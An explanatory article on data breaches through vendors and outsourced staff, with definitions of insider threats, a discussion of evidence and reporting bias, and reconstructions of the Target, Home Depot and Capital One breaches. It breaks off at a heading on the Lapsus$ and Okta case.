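# Breaches through outsourced staff and vendors in the technology industry

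## How outsiders get access, and what evidence their breaches leave

Technology companies give working access to many people they do not employ. Suppliers log in to send invoices, contract agents answer complaints with the customer's file open, and outside firms run many of the computers. An attacker can get a company's data by targeting one of these outsiders instead, by stealing a password, telling a convincing lie or paying a bribe. The outside organisation is a third party, or vendor, and the company that hires it is the client. People who work for the client but are paid by a vendor are outsourced staff. The extended workforce is the widest group and includes everyone who has working access to the client's systems or data but is not its employee.

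Companies give outsiders access for ordinary business reasons. A vendor in Manila can answer a Californian company's support tickets overnight, at lower wages than the company pays its own staff. A small firm that needs a network engineer for four hours a week can pay a contractor for just those hours. A company whose workload doubles in a month can rent servers and bring in contract staff faster than it can buy servers and recruit employees. Companies outsource even security work. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), produced for two British ministries, DSIT and the Home Office, found that 44% of the smallest businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. All of these outsiders need some access to do their work, as a support agent must be able to open a customer's account to fix it.

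### The kinds of outsider

A supplier with a portal account usually has the narrowest access, limited to uploading invoices and looking up purchase orders. A contract support agent sees more because the job involves opening customer records all day. An outsourced help desk may see little customer data, but its staff reset employees' passwords and login devices, so they can give an attacker an employee's access. A managed service provider has administrator access to the IT systems it runs for many clients, so one intrusion at the provider can reach many of them. A cloud host stores the client's data on its own machines, but the client's settings determine who can read it. Vendors also hire subcontractors, with whom the client has no contract and whose names it may not know.

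One AI developer can use most of these at once. The June 2, 2026 version of the company's *Sub-processor list* lists 19 outside firms that process the data of customers who use OpenAI's programming interface or its business and education versions of ChatGPT. Six of them supply cloud infrastructure. TaskUs (in the Philippines) and Accenture (in the Philippines, the United States and Canada) supply customer support and content moderation. Okta supplies the login service. According to OpenAI, support firms process only what a customer chooses to share in a support case, and moderators get samples of content that its models have flagged. For a business that buys ChatGPT, OpenAI is the vendor and TaskUs is a subcontractor that the business did not choose. The list covers only firms that process customer data, so a contractor who repairs servers or labels training data does not have to appear on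 it.

### One login from start to finish

Suppose Fenwick, a company that sells an AI model for drafting insurers' letters, hires a vendor called Calder to answer its customers' questions. Fenwick creates an account for Rosa, who works for Calder, and sends her a username and password. The password is a credential, a general term for the passwords, keys and tokens that systems use to verify who is requesting access.

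Rosa logs in to Fenwick with her password and a six-digit code from an app on her phone. This is multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code or a hardware key. Fenwick's server then sends her browser a token, a long string of characters that the browser includes in every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again for each page. The token is also a credential, so anyone who copies it can act as Rosa until it expires, without her password or phone.

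Rosa opens her first ticket and the customer's billing record appears. Under the rule of least privilege, each account can reach only what its task requires, so Rosa's would open only the records of customers whose tickets she holds. But Fenwick was in a hurry and let every agent search all customers' records and read the company's internal notes. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), the most cited annual count of breaches, calls such excessive privileges a pervasive issue in cloud systems (Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues, 2026). In a sample of vendors' cloud accounts, half of the weak-password and excess-permission problems were still unfixed after almost eight months.

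Suppose an intruder copies Rosa's token at noon. In the internal notes he finds a key that an engineer pasted there, and he uses it to get into an engineering server. From that server he reaches the storage that holds Fenwick's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Moving from the first system entered to others on the same network is called lateral movement. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and Fenwick can't take the copy back, though it could replace a stolen password in a minute.

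When Rosa logs out at six, the server cancels her token. Her account stays open so she can log in the next day, and it remains open until someone closes it.

### Four routes through the same account

News reports often put several different events under one heading such as "vendor breach" or "insider attack". Rosa's account shows how they differ.

Someone may steal Rosa's credentials without her involvement. Malicious software on her laptop might copy the password or the token, or a thief might break into Calder and find a file of logins. A second login factor will usually stop a thief who has only the password, but not one who has the token.

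An attacker may call Rosa, claim to be from Fenwick's IT department, and ask her to read out the code on her phone. Or the attacker may call the help desk, claim to be Rosa, and persuade an agent to register a new phone in her name. Both are social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving a person. The defence depends on how staff check a caller's identity and whether the login method leaves them anything they could read out.

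Bribery is harder to detect. Someone offers Rosa a few months' wages for customer records, and she looks them up and photographs the screen. No login check will catch this, because she is using the right password and phone during her shift. The damage depends on how much her account can access and on whether anyone notices that she viewed 300 records with no ticket attached.

The last route opens after Rosa leaves Calder. She still knows which questions the help desk asks, how Fenwick forms its usernames, and which manager's name gets staff to act quickly. She can use that knowledge or sell it. If Calder forgets to tell Fenwick that she has left, her old login may also still work.

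An insider is a person who misuses access that a company properly gave them, whoever employs them. Rosa is an insider when she takes the bribe, even though Fenwick has never employed her. She is not an insider when a thief copies her token or a caller fools her, because someone else is then misusing her access. After she leaves the job, she is still an insider if she gets back in through the account that Fenwick failed to close, but she is an outsider if she relies only on what she remembers.

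Official definitions set different boundaries, and they disagree mainly about whether a deceived worker counts as an insider threat. *Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, includes "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts", which would cover Rosa's mistake on the phone. The agency's revised guide of September 2026 still covers negligence and unintentional actions, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). An older advisory from CISA's parent department, DHS's *Combating the Insider Threat* (2014), required that the person had "intentionally misused" the access. Definitions also differ on former workers. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* counts anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge, while the DBIR groups former employees with external attackers.

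There is less doubt that a vendor's employee can be an insider. CERT's *Spotlight On*, a series drawn from a database of hundreds of insider cases, devotes an issue to insiders who worked for a "trusted business partner" of the victim. But the DBIR would put a vendor in a separate category, and only if the vendor initiated the incident. Two sources can therefore report quite different numbers of insiders for the same year without either being wrong.

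### What each kind of evidence can show

A reconstruction traces one breach step by step, using logs, documents and testimony from the people involved. It identifies the account, message or connection between two networks that made the breach possible. It cannot establish how often breaches happen that way, because a vivid case may be either typical or unusual.

Good reconstructions of breaches are also scarce, and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) identifies one reason, based on interviews with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 insurance staff. In the United States, lawyers often direct breach investigations so that confidentiality rules will cover the findings. Most of those interviewed discouraged formal written reports, which a plaintiff might obtain. One investigator estimated that formal reports are requested in fewer than 5% of cases,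 since "we would have to document all the screw ups". Another interviewee described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable". The 5% is one person's estimate, but one of the largest American cyber insurers likewise sees a forensic report in under 5% of claims. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods) argues that by shaping these documents, lawyers also limit what regulators and the press can learn. Much of the public reconstruction of breaches therefore falls to legislative staff, criminal courts and government review boards, which have no client to protect.

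Lawsuits supply details that companies would not volunteer, such as internal messages, staffing and the terms of a vendor's contract. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, written by lawyers trying to win. Woods and colleagues note that many suits settle before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, so the allegations may never be tested. An indictment is also only an allegation, but a criminal conviction is stronger evidence because the prosecutor proved the charge or the defendant admitted it.

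Statistics on how often breaches happen depend heavily on definitions. In the DSIT and Home Office survey, 43% of British businesses reported a breach or attack within a year. That total includes phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message, and the median reported cost of a business's most disruptive event was £0. The DBIR counts as breaches only incidents in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 of them, from almost a hundred contributing organisations. It does not count the companies that had no breach, so if a feature occurred in 48% of breaches, that does not mean a company has a 48% chance of experiencing it. The British survey includes businesses with no breach and can therefore be used to estimate a rate, but it relies on what respondents noticed and remembered.

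Experiments can separate causes. A researcher might train a randomly chosen half of a group of support agents, then have an actor telephone all of them with the same false story. If fewer of the trained agents comply, the training is the likely reason. Verizon's analysts acknowledge that breach counts cannot support that inference and leave proof of causation to randomised trials. But experiments tend to be small and short, and an ethics committee will not let a researcher offer real bribes that could ruin participants.

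A threat model is a reasoned account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. It can cover attacks that have not happened or have not been made public, which makes it useful for studying the theft of model weights through a contractor. Its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions about the attacker, and past breaches are the main way to check those assumptions.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

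A breach enters the public record only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it, and large breaches have a better chance of both.

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites an IBM survey that put the average time to detect a breach at more than 200 days. That average excludes breaches that were never found. Clients are often poorly placed to notice problems at a vendor. Only 15% of the British businesses said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, though the figure was 48% among large businesses.

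Disclosure depends on law and incentives. The number of recorded breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to require notices, which suggests that many earlier breaches went unrecorded. Those laws cover personal information, so a theft of source code or model weights may not trigger them. In Britain, 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Of those that reported to someone other than an IT provider or parent company, 5% told clients or customers. Most of these events were minor and most of the businesses were not technology vendors, but the figure still gives clients reason to doubt that a vendor would tell them about a breach.

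Listed companies also seem to withhold some of their worst cases. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed promptly with attacks that companies kept quiet about and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a prompt disclosure and 3.56% in the month after a discovery. Investors may have been penalizing the concealment, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because estimates of the damage and an index of severity also indicated that the concealed attacks were worse.

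The record misses many small breaches and, contrary to the usual assumption, may miss severe ones too. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) restricted its statistics to breaches of more than 50,000 records, partly because larger breaches are more visible and the data on them more complete. But a company may manage to hide even a severe attack, particularly if the stolen material never turns up for sale and no customer complains.

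Even when an organisation discloses a breach, its notice may not show whether the intruder stole a vendor's password or paid a vendor's employee. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), 70% of American breach notices in 2025 gave no information about the attack, up from 45% in 2023. In 2020, nearly every organisation explained what had happened.

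The bias probably also differs between routes. When a deceived help desk lets in a gang that locks the client's files for ransom, the client knows within hours because its systems stop working. A bribed agent who photographs twenty records a week can go on for months, and may never be discovered if she stops in time. So if the public record contains more deceived agents than bribed ones, that is only weak evidence that deception is more common.

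## The 2013 Target breach, as a Senate staff report reconstructed it

In late 2013 thieves copied the details of about 40 million payment cards from the tills of Target, one of the largest American retailers. They had entered Target's network with a refrigeration contractor's login. Target is not a technology company, but few breaches through a vendor have such a full public record, partly because the thieves advertised the cards on a criminal website where outsiders could find them.

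The main reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff wrote for its chairman, John D. Rockefeller. The staff worked from outside experts' analyses and press reports, many of which relied on unnamed investigators and former employees. They acknowledged that the complete story might have to wait for Target's own forensic examination. Firmer evidence comes from John Mulligan, Target's finance chief, who testified to the committee on the date of the report, though he spoke for a company that expected lawsuits. In that testimony, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), he confirmed some of the steps and said he could not explain others.

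### From a contractor's inbox to the tills

KrebsOnSecurity (2014), the website of the independent reporter Brian Krebs, identified the contractor as Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and HVAC (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) firm in Pennsylvania. A week later, sources close to the investigation told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that the thieves had got Fazio's login through malware emailed to its employees at least two months before the card thefts began. Two sources thought the malware was Citadel, a password stealer, but Krebs could not confirm this. Investigators also said that Fazio's main defence was the free version of a malware scanner, which runs only when someone starts it and is not licensed for business use. Mulligan confirmed only that the intruders had obtained an HVAC vendor's credentials.

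Early coverage raised the possibility that Fazio Mechanical Services had been monitoring store temperatures over the network. The firm's *Statement on Target data breach* denied this, saying its connection was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management". It also said the firm's security was "in full compliance with industry practices", which investigators disputed when they spoke to Krebs. According to a former Target employee, nearly all of Target's contractors used a billing system called Ariba and a project portal called Partners Online. Fazio's login probably gave access to both, but neither Fazio nor Target confirmed this.

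Mulligan testified that the intruders appeared to have entered on November 12, through the "outermost portion of our network". Krebs's sources gave the date as November 15.

No one has fully documented in public how the intruders got from a supplier's login to the systems that controlled the tills. Mulligan said they had used "higher-level credentials", but when Rockefeller pressed him on the route he replied, "I don't have the answer to that." A former member of Target's security team told Krebs that Target's administrators probably logged in to the Ariba server with their ordinary internal accounts, so the server must have had some connection to the rest of the corporate network. Krebs and the security firm Dell SecureWorks suggested that the intruders later used a default account in IT management software. The Senate Commerce Committee staff repeated both ideas as possibilities and noted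 that nobody had explained how the intruders learned the default account's password.

The attack on the tills is better documented, because analysts obtained samples of the malware. According to unnamed investigators, the intruders tested it on a small number of tills between November 15 and 28, and had it on most of Target's tills by November 30. When a customer swiped a card, the till briefly held the card's data unencrypted in its memory, and the malware copied it from there. Criminal forums sold the basic version for $1,800 to $2,300. An executive at the antivirus company McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a Homeland Security official told Congress it was "incredibly sophisticated".

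On November 30 the intruders also installed malware on a Target server to move the stolen data out of the network. FireEye, a detection product that Target had bought, raised an urgent alert, then more alerts when the intruders installed new versions around December 2. Target's Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. Target's security team did not act on the alerts, and had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. This account comes from Bloomberg Businessweek. According to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), the magazine's reporters interviewed more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack. A passage of the article reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) adds that the alerts came before any card data had left the network. The security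 company Seculert dated the first transfer to December 2, so Target had perhaps two days after the first FireEye alert in which a response would have kept the card data from leaving.

Mulligan gave a milder account, but he acknowledged that Target's systems had detected some of the intruders' activity and that its security staff had evaluated it. He did not say which alerts the staff saw or why they did not act on them.

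Over the next two weeks the intruders sent out 11 gigabytes of data, working between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably so that the traffic would blend in with normal business activity. Target learned of the theft on the evening of December 12, when the Justice Department told the company about suspicious activity on cards used at its stores. Target found the malware on December 15 and removed it from nearly all its U.S. registers that day. It announced the breach on December 19, a day after Krebs reported it.

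In January Target said the intruders had also taken names, postal addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million people. The committee's staff could not establish how the intruders reached those records. The staff added the two figures to get "as many as 110 million" customers, but Mulligan testified that at least 12 million people were in both groups, which puts the maximum at about 98 million.

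The thieves have not explained how they got from the portal to the tills either. *Breaking the Target* (2017), an academic analysis of the case, reported no arrests. In an interview with KrebsOnSecurity (2024), Mikhail Shefel of Moscow admitted selling the cards and said his team had written the till malware. He blamed another man for the break-ins but gave no evidence, and Krebs's account of the interview does not mention the route to the tills.

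### The kill chain and hindsight

The "kill chain" in the staff report's title is a model that incident responders at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) lists its seven steps as reconnaissance (studying the victim), weaponization (preparing malware), delivery (sending it), exploitation (getting it to run), installation (securing a lasting foothold), command-and-control (directing the malware from outside), and actions on objectives (taking what the attacker came for). The attacker has to complete every step, so in principle a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

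The committee's staff went through the seven steps and found about a dozen measures that might have stopped the breach. Fazio could have trained its employees to recognise fraudulent emails. Target could have published less about its suppliers online, required them to log in with a second factor, removed default accounts, acted on the FireEye alerts, or allowed uploads only to approved servers.

Every step looks stoppable in the reconstruction because the reader already knows which events mattered. Target's systems logged more than a billion events on an average day. Software reduced these to a few hundred for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases daily. One FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff conceded that it could have looked like a false alarm if the system raised alarms often. Judging the people on duty fairly would require knowing how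 many similar alerts had proved harmless that autumn, but neither Mulligan nor the committee's staff gave a figure.

Some of the measures might also have achieved less than the staff's list implies. Blocking uploads to Russia would not have stopped transfers to the hacked computers in Miami and Brazil that Krebs's sources described. The staff suggested watching for Fazio's login in parts of the network where it did not belong, but thought the intruders were unlikely to still be using it by then. Even if Target had stopped one attempt, the intruders had a month inside the network to try again.

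The kill chain model fits the case awkwardly because it describes a single attack, such as one fraudulent email, and there were at least two here, one on Fazio and one on Target. The staff counted the email to Fazio as "delivery" and the malware running on Target's systems as "exploitation". The model has no step for lateral movement, so the staff discussed the attackers' move from the supplier portal to the payment systems under "installation". *Tecnicas Avanzadas de Ciberseguridad* (2023), a Spanish-language paper on the kill chain, makes a related objection, that real attackers jump between stages.

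Two of the staff's criticisms are stronger than the rest. The first is about missed alerts. Two separate products flagged the same server within days, which is harder to excuse than one missed alert. The second is about keeping the tills separate from the rest of the network, which would have helped even if nobody had recognised the attack.

### What Verizon's consultants found inside

Days after the breach became public, Target hired consultants from Verizon, which publishes the DBIR, to test its network. They worked from December 21 to March 1. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained a copy of their confidential report, which Target had commissioned "in anticipation of litigation". Target would neither confirm nor deny that the report was authentic.

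The consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system" from the core of the network, including the tills. In one test they took over a deli meat scale and used it to communicate with the tills in another store. Target's staff did not follow its password policy. Several servers held a file of valid logins, and some database and web servers still had weak or default administrator passwords. Within a week the consultants cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86%. They also broke into unpatched systems without a login, and eventually used what they learned there to get into an administrator account with full access to the network.

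These tests show what an intruder could have done, though the thieves may have used none of the same openings. But the results are hard to reconcile with Mulligan's testimony, less than four weeks after the tests ended, that to his understanding Target had "proper segmentation in place". Segmentation means dividing a network so that someone in one part cannot reach another. As evidence, Mulligan cited the payment card security assessment that Target passed in September 2013. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told KrebsOnSecurity that the standard did not require companies to keep payment systems on a separate network, so passing the assessment is weak evidence of segmentation. Experts interviewed by The New York Times described Target's system as "remarkably open".

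### Was the vendor the weak point?

Fazio may have been the weak point, but its login was one of many, so a more careful contractor would not necessarily have kept the thieves out. The reports about the malicious email and the free scanner do point to Fazio, and when Rockefeller asked whether poor vendor security had been a factor, Mulligan said yes. Another of Verizon's tests also supports this reading. For eleven days in February 2014 the consultants tried to break in from the internet and failed to get control of any system they tested. But Target had been repairing its defences for weeks by then, and even at face value the result suggests only that an outsider needed a valid login.

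On the other reading, any stolen low-level login would have been enough, because intruders could move freely once inside Target's network. Verizon's internal tests are the best evidence for this. Fazio's account was for invoices and project paperwork, so its intended access cannot explain how the intruders reached the tills. The thieves probably did not pick Fazio in advance. Krebs thought it more likely that they had sent malware to many addresses and then looked through the victims for a useful one. If Fazio had deleted the email, another of Target's contractors might have opened it.

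The second reading explains the size of the theft better, but the undocumented step leaves a gap. Verizon's consultants started on the internal network, and it is not clear that Fazio's login gave access to it. Krebs wrote in 2015 that the thieves had stolen credentials for a virtual private network, a remote connection that can place a user inside the client's network. If so, the weaknesses Verizon found could account for nearly everything that followed. But if the login opened only a billing website, the intruders first had to get from the server behind it to the internal network. In that case, any supplier's login to the same website might have worked, but a stolen password for some other outside service might not have.

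Mulligan testified that Target rated vendors by risk and did not evaluate those it considered low-risk. A former manager of Target's vendors told Krebs that the company required a second login factor from such firms only "in rare cases". Litan defended that choice, assuming Target believed its network was properly segmented. A contractor who can reach only an invoicing page needs little scrutiny, but a low-risk rating is wrong if that page connects to the rest of the network.

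### Home Depot, 2014

According to Home Depot (2014), intruders entered the edge of the home improvement chain's network a few months later with a vendor's username and password. The login "did not provide direct access" to the tills, but the intruders then acquired higher-level rights and installed custom malware on self-checkout machines. A case study from ODNI, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, dates the entry to April and the malware to June.

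Unlike the public record on Target, the record on Home Depot shows how the intruders raised their privileges. According to ODNI, they used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that was unknown at the time. Home Depot had no patch to install, so this case is weaker evidence of a carelessly open network. It does support the narrower point that the vendor's account needed no special privileges.

KrebsOnSecurity's *Home Depot* (2014) recounts that outsiders were the first to notice the Home Depot breach, as at Target. Banks found their customers' cards for sale on the website that had sold the Target cards. The intruders took 56 million card numbers, more than at Target, and 53 million email addresses. They might have taken more if they had also targeted the ordinary tills. Krebs, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that they went after 7,500 self-checkout lanes because Home Depot's computers clearly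 labelled those as payment terminals, but listed another 70,000 ordinary tills only by number.

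## The 2019 Capital One breach, as the criminal trial recorded it

In 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineer, stole data from Capital One, a large American credit card company that used AWS as its cloud host. She downloaded the personal information of about 106 million people, roughly 100 million in the United States and the rest in Canada. The intruders at Target and Home Depot had used a vendor's login, whereas Thompson had once worked for the vendor.

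The evidence for the Capital One breach is better than for the Target breach. Staff from Capital One and Amazon testified at Thompson's trial, Capital One's logs date her main steps, and a jury convicted her. News reports usually introduce her as a former Amazon employee, so readers may assume that she got in because of her old job.

### From the firewall to the storage

Thompson joined AWS in May 2015 and left in 2016. She began breaking into AWS customers' accounts more than two years after leaving, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. She used a program to scan millions of public internet addresses associated with AWS for vulnerable systems, without knowing in advance whose servers she would find. *Clouded Judgment* (Cassidy, 2023), a magazine feature with the fullest account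 of the testimony, compares the scan to testing 37 million doorknobs at once.

She was looking for a mistake in the settings of a web application firewall, a server that filters the requests people send to a website. Capital One ran one on a machine it rented from AWS. It should have passed requests only to the website behind it, but it also passed them to other destinations inside the cloud, so an outsider could send a request that seemed to come from the firewall server itself. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

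One such destination was the cloud's internal information service, which a rented server uses to look up details about itself. An AWS customer can assign a server a role, which is a list of the things that server may do. The information service then issues temporary credentials for that role, and like Rosa's token, they work for anyone who copies them.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), which an FBI agent swore to on the day of the arrest, describes a file with three commands. The first obtained credentials for the firewall's role, the second listed more than 700 of Capital One's storage folders, and the third copied data from those the role could open. Capital One ran the commands itself and confirmed that they worked. A firewall has little need for access to credit card applications. If Capital One had applied the principle of least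 privilege to the role, Thompson's credentials would still have been valid but would have given access to little data.

Capital One's logs showed an attempt to reach its data on March 12, 2019. On March 22 someone used the role to list the folders several times and copy files of credit card applications. Capital One had encrypted some of the data or replaced it with stand-in values, but applicants' names, addresses, birth dates and credit histories were readable. Cassidy reports that about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers were taken.

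Capital One told the FBI that the firewall's role did not ordinarily list folders. Software could therefore have flagged the March 22 command, whoever had sent it. That is a judgement in hindsight, but an alert about something a server does not normally do should be easier to interpret than the generically named malware alerts at Target.

### The warnings and the other victims

Neither Capital One nor Amazon discovered the theft, though both had a hint of it in May. At an Amazon staff conference in Seattle, a colleague handed the AWS security engineer Eric Brandwine a note with an internet address belonging to Capital One. The note described an open proxy (a server that forwards other people's requests) and added "Can Hit IMS", which presumably meant the internal information service. AWS passed the warning to Capital One, which found nothing it thought worth pursuing.

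The defence suggested at trial that Thompson might have been behind the note, but she did not testify, and according to Cassidy the judge called the idea "an unproven fact". Thompson had already copied Capital One's files, so a better response in May would not have prevented the theft, but it might have exposed it two months sooner.

In June, Thompson sent Twitter messages to Kat Valentine, a security consultant who did not know her, saying that she had Capital One's data and wanted to distribute it. Valentine suspected a prank and eventually blocked her. In July she looked at Thompson's links again, and on July 17 she emailed the address where Capital One takes reports of security flaws. Her email pointed to a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the file's web address contained Thompson's full name. Capital One learned of the theft from this email, nearly four months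 after Thompson copied the data in March. The company confirmed the intrusion on July 19 and contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*. Agents arrested Thompson ten days later.

The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson had obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30 of them. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes seven unnamed organisations besides Capital One, including a state agency, a foreign telecommunications group, a public university and a company that sells data and threat protection. It dates the intrusion at the security company to March 5, a week before the first logged attempt on Capital One. Two others supplied call-centre and education technology to other organisations. Those customers' data may also have been exposed, though the indictment does not mention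 any.

She also created servers in some victims' accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which earns coins by doing large amounts of computation. The victims paid for the computing, and Cassidy puts her earnings at about $10,000.

### Capital One's settings and Amazon's design

AWS protects its data centres and the software that runs them, and customers protect the data they store there. Steve Schuster, who led incident response at AWS, told the jury that responsibility for the breach "ended up on Capital One's side". Michael Fisk, Capital One's deputy security chief, admitted that the company had misconfigured the firewall.

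By Fisk's account, Capital One's security team had 700 people and a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank was also heavily regulated, and in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues examine why compliance requirements did not help prevent the theft. Target had passed a security assessment shortly before its own breach.

In August 2019, Stephen Schmidt, the AWS security chief, answered questions from Senator Ron Wyden in a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Schmidt blamed the firewall's settings and said that permissions "likely broader than intended" had made matters worse. He believed the attacker had used SSRF but called it one of several ways she might have reached the data once she was through the firewall. Amazon also told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that it was inaccurate to say the information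 service had caused the breach "in any way".

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Amazon. They wrote that Google had built in mandatory protection against SSRF in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that Amazon had probably known of the weakness since a researcher demonstrated it publicly in 2014. According to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, the senators attached an email as proof that Amazon knew about such attacks. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren pushes for Senate investigation of Amazon over Capital One hack*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the consultant Scott Piper had warned Amazon by email before the theft. Amazon called the senators' letter "baseless". The FTC confirmed receiving the letter and declined to comment further.

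Amazon's defence is sound in that Capital One could have prevented the theft by configuring the firewall correctly, and could have made it much smaller by limiting the role's permissions. But Amazon determined how much damage a firewall mistake could do, because its information service gave credentials to anyone who could send a request through the server. The best evidence for the senators' view is that at least 200 organisations gave up credentials to the same person in a few months, so the product probably makes the error too easy to make or too damaging. An outside engineer told KrebsOnSecurity that working with AWS takes specialised knowledge that is "hard to learn and hard to get right". But 200 is presumably a small share of AWS's customers, so most either avoided the mistake or the scan missed them.

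Schmidt's letter is weakest where it says that AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises of its customers. Two weeks earlier, the U.S. Attorney's Office had filed a complaint citing messages in which Thompson seemed to refer to intrusions at several companies, government bodies and educational institutions. Schmidt may have been excluding everything Thompson did, or AWS may not yet have known how she got into the others. He allowed that there might have been a small number of cases that nobody had reported to AWS. CIO Dive also reports that AWS planned to scan public internet addresses for its customers' firewalls, much as Thompson had done.

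In November 2019 Amazon released a second version of the information service. To get credentials from it, a program must present a session token, which it obtains through a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely forward. Amazon kept the first version running, so the change protected only customers who turned off the old version.

### The verdict and the two sentences

The defence did not dispute that Thompson had scanned for faulty firewalls and obtained credentials through them. Her lawyer, Brian Klein, argued that anyone could have done the same. The main dispute at trial was whether a company that unwittingly leaves its data open to the public has authorised people to take it. The prosecutor, Jessica Manca, compared the credentials to dropped keys, which let the finder into a house but do not give permission to enter.

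In June 2022 the jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six computer crimes, and acquitted her of aggravated identity theft and access device fraud. By then, Capital One had been fined $80 million and had settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

Federal guidelines suggested 168 to 210 months in prison for Paige Thompson, and prosecutors asked for 84. In October 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already spent in custody and five years of probation, three of them in home detention. She had neither sold nor shared the data, and he gave weight to her mental health, her history of trauma and the treatment she might face in prison as a transgender woman.

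The Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence in March 2025 by two votes to one. The majority held that Lasnik had relied too heavily on Thompson's personal history and had given no meaningful weight to deterring others, although he had said that some hackers would risk 100 days in jail for a large enough payoff. It also rejected his finding that she was "tortured and tormented" by what she had done, because she had bragged about it and encouraged others to do the same. Judge Jennifer Sung dissented because she thought her colleagues had substituted their own view of the right sentence for the trial judge's and had taken some of his remarks out of context.

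Lasnik imposed essentially the same sentence again in November 2025. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* quotes him admitting that he did a "poor job of articulating the reasons" the first time. He acknowledged the appeals court's view on deterrence but decided that other considerations outweighed it, including that Thompson had not reoffended in three years under supervision. She still owes $40.7 million in restitution. No further appeal seems to have been reported.

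### Was Thompson an insider?

Strictly speaking, Thompson was an outsider, because she took her credentials from the victims' own servers. Neither the FBI complaint nor the indictment's account of the scheme mentions an Amazon login, an internal tool or a confidential document. The charges also fit this reading, because the U.S. Attorney's Office accused Thompson of using a computer "without authorization". American law separately forbids "exceeding authorized access", which is the more natural charge for an employee who abuses a login.

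CISA's definition of an insider includes former staff, so it would cover Thompson at Amazon. It would not obviously cover her at Capital One, whose data she took but where she had never worked. The DBIR would class her as an external attacker.

Her job may still have helped her. She had worked for a year or more as a systems engineer on S3, the AWS storage service, which would have prepared her well to guess what a firewall's role might be able to open. It may also be why she scanned AWS's addresses rather than another cloud company's.

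But most of what she needed was public, including the addresses. Customers use the same commands to list and copy folders in their own storage. The SSRF demonstration that the senators cited was in 2014, the year before Amazon hired her. Her choice of AWS didn't require inside knowledge either, because if the senators were right about Google and Microsoft, Amazon was the obvious target for anyone using this technique. Klein's claim that anyone could have done it served his client and is surely too strong, since few people could write the scanner, but many cloud engineers who had never worked for Amazon probably could. The jury did not have to decide where she had learned her skills, so the trial did little to settle how much her job at Amazon contributed.

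The usual precautions for departing staff, such as closing all of her accounts on the day she left Amazon, would not have kept her out. A correct firewall setting, a narrower role or an alert on the folder listing would have worked as well against her as against an attacker who had never worked at Amazon.

The case shows that a former cloud employee with no remaining access could cause at least $40 million in damage. It can't be used to estimate how often former cloud staff carry out such attacks, which would require knowing how many people with similar skills have left cloud companies, how many of them later attacked customers, and how often equally skilled people from elsewhere did so. The case is also a poor guide because Thompson exposed herself by posting the commands under her own name and then seeking out a stranger to tell. An attacker who did the same thing but kept quiet might never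 have faced trial, whether or not they had worked for a cloud company.

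## Lapsus$ and the Okta support contractor, as a government board reviewed them

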